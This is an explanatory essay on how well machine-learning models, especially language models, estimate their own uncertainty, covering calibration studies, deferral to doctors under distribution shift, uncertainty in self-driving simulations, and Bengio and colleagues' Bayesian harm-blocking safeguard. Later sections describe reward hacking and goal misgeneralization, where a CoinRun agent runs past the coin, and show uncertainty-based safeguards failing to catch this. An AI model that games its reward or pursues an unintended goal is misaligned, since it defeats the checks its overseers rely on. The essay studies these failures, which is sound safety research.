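They expected base models, which have only learned to predict text, to be well calibrated. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all other meanings as a single alternative, the model's expected log loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training minimises log loss, so it should already have made this easy correction. But the model can make the correction only if it can predict,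 before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. This is reasonable to expect when the question asks for the capital of France, but not when the answer requires a long calculation.

More than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models supported this. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. These results are evidence against a simple rule that larger models are better calibrated, which *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) had suggested after comparing two models. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

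Calibration often got worse when developers trained base models further to give answers that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had already documented this effect. It probably occurs because a reward for good answers is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is calibrated, and it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gives A is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward. But all 50 of its samples agree, so its confidence is 1 instead of 0.6.

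Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones was much less so. This result fits their theory, because imitation training uses log loss and preference training does not.

Step-by-step reasoning can also worsen calibration, but not always in the same direction. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but errors in the reasoning led many samples to other answers. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer, the confidence, measured as the share of samples that agree, is only 0.6. Averages of calibrated image networks are underconfident for much the same reason.

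*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses well-calibrated base models, which have had only pretraining, to correct the confidence of models that have been trained further. The method compares the two models and needs no labelled answers. With a Gemma 3 model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Better-calibrated reference models gave better results.

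### Confidence stated in words

Most people who use a chatbot see one answer, perhaps with a phrase such as "I am 80% sure", rather than its token probabilities or 50 sampled answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging as three separate signals, and warn that one can be well calibrated while another is not. A result for one signal therefore may not hold for the others.

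*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

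Sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test in which only difficulty changes. A model predicts a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gives the probability that the prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident when the range was wide.

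Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people. It appears whenever confidence follows accuracy only loosely, because confidence then stays too near the middle. The image models that Hekler and colleagues tested also had low confidence on easy photographs, and their confidence responded weakly to difficult ones. Because a shift usually makes a task harder, this pattern is probably the most useful general form of the 2020 lesson about overconfidence.

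Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, but the reasoning models were less confident, averaging 53.5% compared with 66.5% for the chat models. So reasoning seems to improve the calibration of stated confidence, even though it can harm the calibration of repeated samples.

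Slightly newer models do well on some tests. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with four options each, and scored the models' stated confidence by the Brier score. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

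| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One person with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a good score does not by itself show good calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated on average and scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence must have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

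Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing, although some of those five were reasonably accurate. The worst, Flash-Lite, was also one of the newest, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score. The human comparison is weak evidence because it used only one volunteer, who had a minute per question. Newer models may have surpassed the two best since the test in July 2026, but the successors to those two are not necessarily better calibrated on every kind of question.

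### Unfamiliar questions

A language model's training data have no clear boundary, so researchers usually study shift by fitting a confidence estimator on one kind of question and testing it on another. This shows whether the estimator transfers, though the model itself may have seen both kinds in training.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The training used math questions, and the tests included difficult science questions and general trivia. On both, models were better calibrated than those trained to give a single confidence estimate, but clear errors remained. The paper treats SimpleQA, a third test set of short factual questions, as a more extreme shift and discusses it separately.

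*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from the agreement between a model's answers. When fitted on one group of languages and tested on another, the method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that used token probabilities to predict agreement was well calibrated on familiar questions, but it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities on new kinds of mathematics. This was apparently because the relation between probability and agreement changed from one dataset to the next.

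Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, failed in the same way on blurred photographs, so the 2020 advice to test calibration on shifted data applies to language models almost unchanged. Developers rarely publish such tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration, though they may have missed isolated cases. For now, anyone who wants to rely on a model's confidence for a new kind of question has to collect labelled examples and measure the calibration themselves.

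## Is knowing when you don't know a safety property?

Reliable uncertainty estimates can make a system safer, but only if a person or a cautious fallback can take over in time. They don't help with mistakes that the model's uncertainty can't reflect, such as pursuing the wrong goal. The courses cover both limits only briefly, because their examples usually have a doctor or driver ready to step in.

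### What the courses promise

The 2020 tutorial's lecturers make their strongest safety claim in their abstract, which also appears on the NeurIPS page for their question session, *(Track2) Practical Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning Q&A*. They warn that overconfident predictions are a problem in healthcare, self-driving cars and language systems, "where there are considerable safety implications". Safety is less prominent in the slides, where Tran and colleagues show it as one of nine uses of uncertainty and robustness. Others, such as active learning, mainly save time and money. They end the motivation section by saying that "some models that know when they are wrong, are useful", and "useful" seems a better word than "safe" for most of what they teach. A year later, Tran and Nado listed "large model safety" as a use of deferral, next to Google's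 health and assistant products, but didn't explain it.

Gal makes the case most directly, telling students that handing control to automated systems can threaten lives. He says that in the fatal 2016 crash, a system that estimated its own uncertainty could have alerted the driver to take over the steering or passed the uncertainty on to the decision-making software.

The second option matters because a self-driving car works in stages. One model detects cars and pedestrians, another predicts where they will go, and a set of rules then chooses an action. If the first model gives "trailer" a probability of 0.2 and "sky" 0.8 but passes on only its best guess, the rules receive no sign that the car should brake. Both options would have required the first model's prediction to be uncertain, and neither would have prevented the crash if it had given "sky" a probability of 0.999.

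Hauberg promises less. He warns that unreliable uncertainty is "directly harmful", so a method's uncertainty estimates have to be reliable, and he doubts that current Bayesian methods meet that condition.

Wilson makes no safety argument for Bayesian deep learning. He calls uncertainty "crucial for decision making", but his other reasons are more accurate predictions, past success and a better understanding of why networks generalise. The word "safe" appears in his slides only in the title of a paper he cites.

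### Where the safety argument comes from

Much of the argument goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which proposed five research problems related to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. One was robustness to distribution shift. Ovadia and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that such robustness is "necessary for the safe deployment of machine learning", which is weaker than claiming it is enough. Reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn a high reward, is a separate problem on the list.

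"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then uses them in an office. It also describes a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor reviews the case, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly predicts, with high confidence, that a region needs more electricity. Safety checks can fail in the same way. If a robot relies on a vision model to confirm that its route is clear, the check can fail without warning in an unfamiliar scene.

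Amodei and colleagues want a model to perform well on new data and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request help. A model may be able to detect that it is performing badly even when it cannot perform well. They discuss estimating a model's error rate on unlabeled new data by making assumptions about how errors are distributed.

If two classifiers choose between two classes, have the same error rate e and make independent mistakes, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of inputs. Assuming the error rate is below half, 18% disagreement means an error rate of 10%, and a rise to 42% at a new hospital means the error rate has risen to 30%. The weak point is the independence assumption, since networks trained on the same data share many mistakes. Two classifiers that always made the same mistakes would never disagree, so the estimated error rate would be zero.

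*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) connects particular causes of shift to particular safety issues by comparing their mathematical definitions. It criticizes earlier studies because each linked shift to only one aspect of safety, such as robustness or alignment.

### Is calibration separate from general ability?

If models became better calibrated simply by becoming more capable, there would be little reason to count work on calibration as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked many safety benchmarks to see whether scores rise with general capability. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

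For language models, they collected scores on 12 tests of general ability and used the weighted combination that varies most between models as a capability score. This combination accounts for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. For calibration, they used 44 image models and measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

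Ren and colleagues place calibration among the areas where the correlation with capability is relatively low. They count anything below 40% as low. By comparison, MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 79%. Nakkiran and colleagues later found a similar pattern, in which more accurate base language models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Improving calibration therefore seems to require separate work from improving capability.

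Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score also improves when a model becomes more accurate, so a company could use it to present an ordinary gain in accuracy as a safety improvement.

Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The alphabetical order of models' names is presumably unrelated to their ability, but it doesn't measure safety. To find out whether calibration prevents harm, one has to look at the decisions people make with it.

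### What a wrong probability costs

The tutorial's eye-disease example assigns a loss of 10 to missing a disease and 1 to a false alarm. Now add the option of referring the patient to a doctor, at an assumed cost of 0.5, and assume for the moment that the doctor is always right. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected losses are

- 10p for sending the patient home
- 1 − p for treating the patient as diseased
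- 0.5 for a referral.

Referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.05 and 0.5. If the true probability is 0.2 but the model reports 0.02, the clinic sends the patient home at an expected loss of 2, four times the loss from a referral. The table compares this with other errors.

| True probability | Reported | Action | Expected loss | Loss of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | Send home | 2.00 | 0.50 |
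| 0.02 | 0.20 | Refer | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | Refer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Treat as diseased | 0.70 | 0.50 |

An error does harm only if it changes the action. Reporting 0.10 instead of 0.40 is a 30-point error but does no harm, while the 18-point error in the first row does the most harm of any in the table. ECE would rate the 30-point error as worse. A clinic should therefore check calibration most carefully near its thresholds, especially for patients it is about to send home.

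The tutorial's flowchart for deferral has a single confidence threshold, but these losses require two. Sending a patient home requires 95% confidence that the patient is healthy, while treating a patient requires only 50% confidence that the patient has the disease. If the clinic used 95% for both, it would refer a patient with an 80% chance of disease, for a loss of 0.5, although treating that patient has an expected loss of 0.2.

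A clinic with no model could refer every patient at a cost of 0.5 each, so for the patients in the first row the overconfident model is worse than having no model. With a calibrated model that gave every patient the average probability, say 0.2, the clinic would also refer everybody, which would save the doctors no work.

### Referring patients in another country

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner, Tran, Nado, Gal and colleagues (2022) tested whether deferral works under distribution shift, using the same eye disease. They trained 50-layer networks to recognise cases serious enough to threaten sight. They then removed the images with the highest uncertainty under each method, as if referring them to a doctor, and scored the predictions on the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, the score should improve as more images are referred.

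Deferral worked well in one test where the training images showed moderate disease at worst and the test images showed severe cases. Every test image was of a diseased eye, so accuracy was the share that the network recognised as diseased. The dropout network reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the images, while an ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. This shift was fairly easy to handle, though, because many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the moderate ones.

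In the other test, Band and colleagues trained on 35,126 images from the United States and tested on 2,929 from India, where the patients and the cameras were different. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating diseased eyes from healthy ones.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
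| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Variational inference | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

Referral improved every method on the American images but made most of them worse on the Indian ones, where the ordinary network's most confident predictions distinguished diseased eyes from healthy ones barely better than guessing.

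The results look slightly better when measured by accuracy. Referring 70% of the American images to a doctor cut the ensemble's error rate from 9.7% to 2.1%. On the Indian images, the error rate was 12.5% with no referral, 7.6% when half of the images were referred and 9.9% when 70% were. Referral helped, but on the Indian images the error rate was higher among the most confident 30% of predictions than among the most confident 50%.

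A hospital could easily have missed this failure. With no referral, the AUROC was higher in India than in the United States, and essentially all the methods met the British health service's minimum standard for automated screening in India, while only the dropout methods met it on the American images. Variational inference gave the most useful uncertainty in India among the methods in the table, but it had the lowest AUROC on the American images, so a hospital choosing a method by its own data would have rejected it.

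The experiment used stored images and no doctors, so it measures only the quality of the uncertainty estimates. It is still good evidence against relying on deferral in a new place without testing it there. Lehmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure when they tested deferral on cloudy satellite images.

### Driving on unfamiliar roads

The University of Oxford course ends with a more encouraging case. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues, again including Gal, used an ensemble to plan a car's route as well as to raise an alarm. They trained several networks to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. The car scores each possible path with every network.

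For example, three networks might give two paths these log-likelihoods, where higher is better:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5.0 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Slow down | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

A car with only the first network would swerve. Choosing by the average or the worst score across the networks makes it slow down instead. The variance measures how much the networks' scores for a path differ, and the car can request help if the variance is high for the path it has chosen. Here the variance for slowing down is low, so the car can slow down without requesting help, even though the scores for swerving differ widely.

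Filos and colleagues trained their networks on an expert's driving in one simulated town, then tested them on kinds of road the town didn't have. A trip counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planning method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
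| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The ensemble helped only when the car responded cautiously to disagreement between the networks. Choosing the path with the best score from any network relies on the most optimistic estimate, and it did worse than a single network on roundabouts. The average and worst-score methods differed by no more than the variation between runs.

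To test whether uncertainty could predict crashes, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before it. The ensemble's disagreement was a useful signal, but a single network's likelihood was not. They then let the car hand over to an expert whenever the disagreement passed a threshold, and retrained it on what the expert did. Its success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations.

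This is some of the better evidence for Gal's argument about the 2016 crash, but the system is still far from safe. The best method still failed on 58% of roundabout trips. The expert was also the simulator's autopilot, which, unlike a human driver, is always ready to take over instantly.

### When nobody can answer the warning

A human driver may need several seconds to understand a scene before taking over. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that a system may not have time to ask a person for help, may ask too often for anyone to keep up, and needs something safe to do while it waits.

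Frequent false alarms are a problem even when people have time to react. An hour of driving contains 900 four-second periods. If a detector goes off in only 5% of the harmless ones, the driver gets about 45 false alarms an hour and will probably start to ignore them.

The number of doctors limits how many referrals a clinic can handle. Band and colleagues suggest using a referral curve to set a threshold that the staff can manage, for instance 20% of patients, which is 200 referrals a week in a clinic that sees 1,000. If a new camera makes the model rightly uncertain about 60% of the images, the doctors have 600 patients to see. A good uncertainty estimate produces the most warnings just after a shift, when the clinic may be least prepared for them. If the managers raise the threshold to clear the queue, they accept predictions that the model has correctly marked as doubtful.

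Doctors also make mistakes. If a doctor misses 5% of diseased eyes, the expected loss from a referral rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of disease. Referral is then the best choice only up to p = 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a perfect doctor. This correction is fairly mild, so the case for referral still holds.

When humans respond too slowly, the best solution is to give the system a cautious action it can take by itself. Amodei and colleagues mention methods that keep a machine within reach of a region known to be safe, though in 2016 they knew of no work that combined these methods with detecting unfamiliar data. Filos and colleagues' car does something similar when it picks the path that no network scores very badly. Amodei and colleagues also suggest that an agent could reduce its uncertainty, for example by moving closer to a speaker it can't hear. Similarly, a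 diagnostic system could request a second photograph before calling a doctor.

### Certain about the wrong goal

A system can also be competent and confident while pursuing something its designers didn't intend. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to get the coin.

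More varied training reduces the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins in any position. But designers must think of the variation in advance.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty could solve the problem. They let the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in random places, then chose the action. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the probability of the most likely action, on 1,000 levels.

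The agent did better with any of the five measures than with no help, but it rarely asked for help near the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to help. A detector that used the agent's internal features to spot unusual observations did only about as well as asking at random.

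To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which a real designer couldn't do. One received the raw image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal features. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's features therefore don't seem to represent the coin. Running right always led to the reward in training, so the agent could succeed without detecting the coin.

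This seriously limits uncertainty as a safeguard, because a network can't be unsure about the meaning of something it doesn't represent. The result comes from one game and one training method, and large pretrained models represent far more of what they see, so this explanation may not apply to them. But in a model of any size, uncertainty about which action best serves a goal is different from uncertainty about whether the goal is right, and the courses only teach methods for estimating whether predictions are correct.

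### Caution based on the worst plausible theory

One reply is to make the goal itself one of the things the system is uncertain about. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues prove bounds on the probability that an action causes harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. A safeguard based on their result would work like this:

1. Start with a list of theories, each with a prior probability, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
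2. Keep every theory that is still plausible enough, where a small number α sets the cut-off.
3. For each action the agent proposes, compute the probability of harm under every remaining theory.
4. Block the action if the highest of these probabilities is above a chosen limit.

Suppose one theory about CoinRun is that the designers want the agent to get the coin, and another is that they want it to reach the end of the level. Ordinary training levels fit both theories equally well, so each keeps a probability of 0.5. When the coin appears in the middle of a level, running past it is a failure under the first theory, and the safeguard blocks that move before the agent makes the mistake. None of the five measures reliably did this.

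The guarantee holds if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, where δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays on the list forever, so the highest probability of harm on the list is never below the true one. The proof uses the fact that, if the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior probability doesn't rise on average as data arrive. The chance that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory's posterior probability stays above δ times its prior, and so above α.

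The bound holds for every action at every time, including in situations unlike any before. This is a much stronger guarantee than calibration, which can fail when the population changes.

The drawback is that the safeguard has to be very cautious. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and the designers choose δ = 0.05, so α has to be below 0.005. Suppose also that one theory has a probability of 0.99 and predicts harm with a probability of 0.001, while another has a probability of 0.01 and predicts harm with a probability of 0.9. The Bayesian average puts the risk at about 1%, but the second theory is still on the list, so the safeguard uses its 90% estimate and would probably block the action. If the true theory's prior were one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005. The list would then contain so many strange theories that the safeguard might block every action.

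The designers don't know which theory is true, so they can't be sure they have set α low enough. If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero and the guarantee offers no protection. The calculation also requires an accurate posterior, which nobody can compute for a large neural network, and a definition of harm that works under every theory.

Filos and colleagues' worst-score planner is a rough version of the same idea, with a few networks in place of the list of theories. It got more cars through the roundabouts than a single network did, so the approach can be useful without the proof. But the networks all learned from the same driver in the same town, and if they all make the same mistake about a roundabout, even the worst score will look safe.
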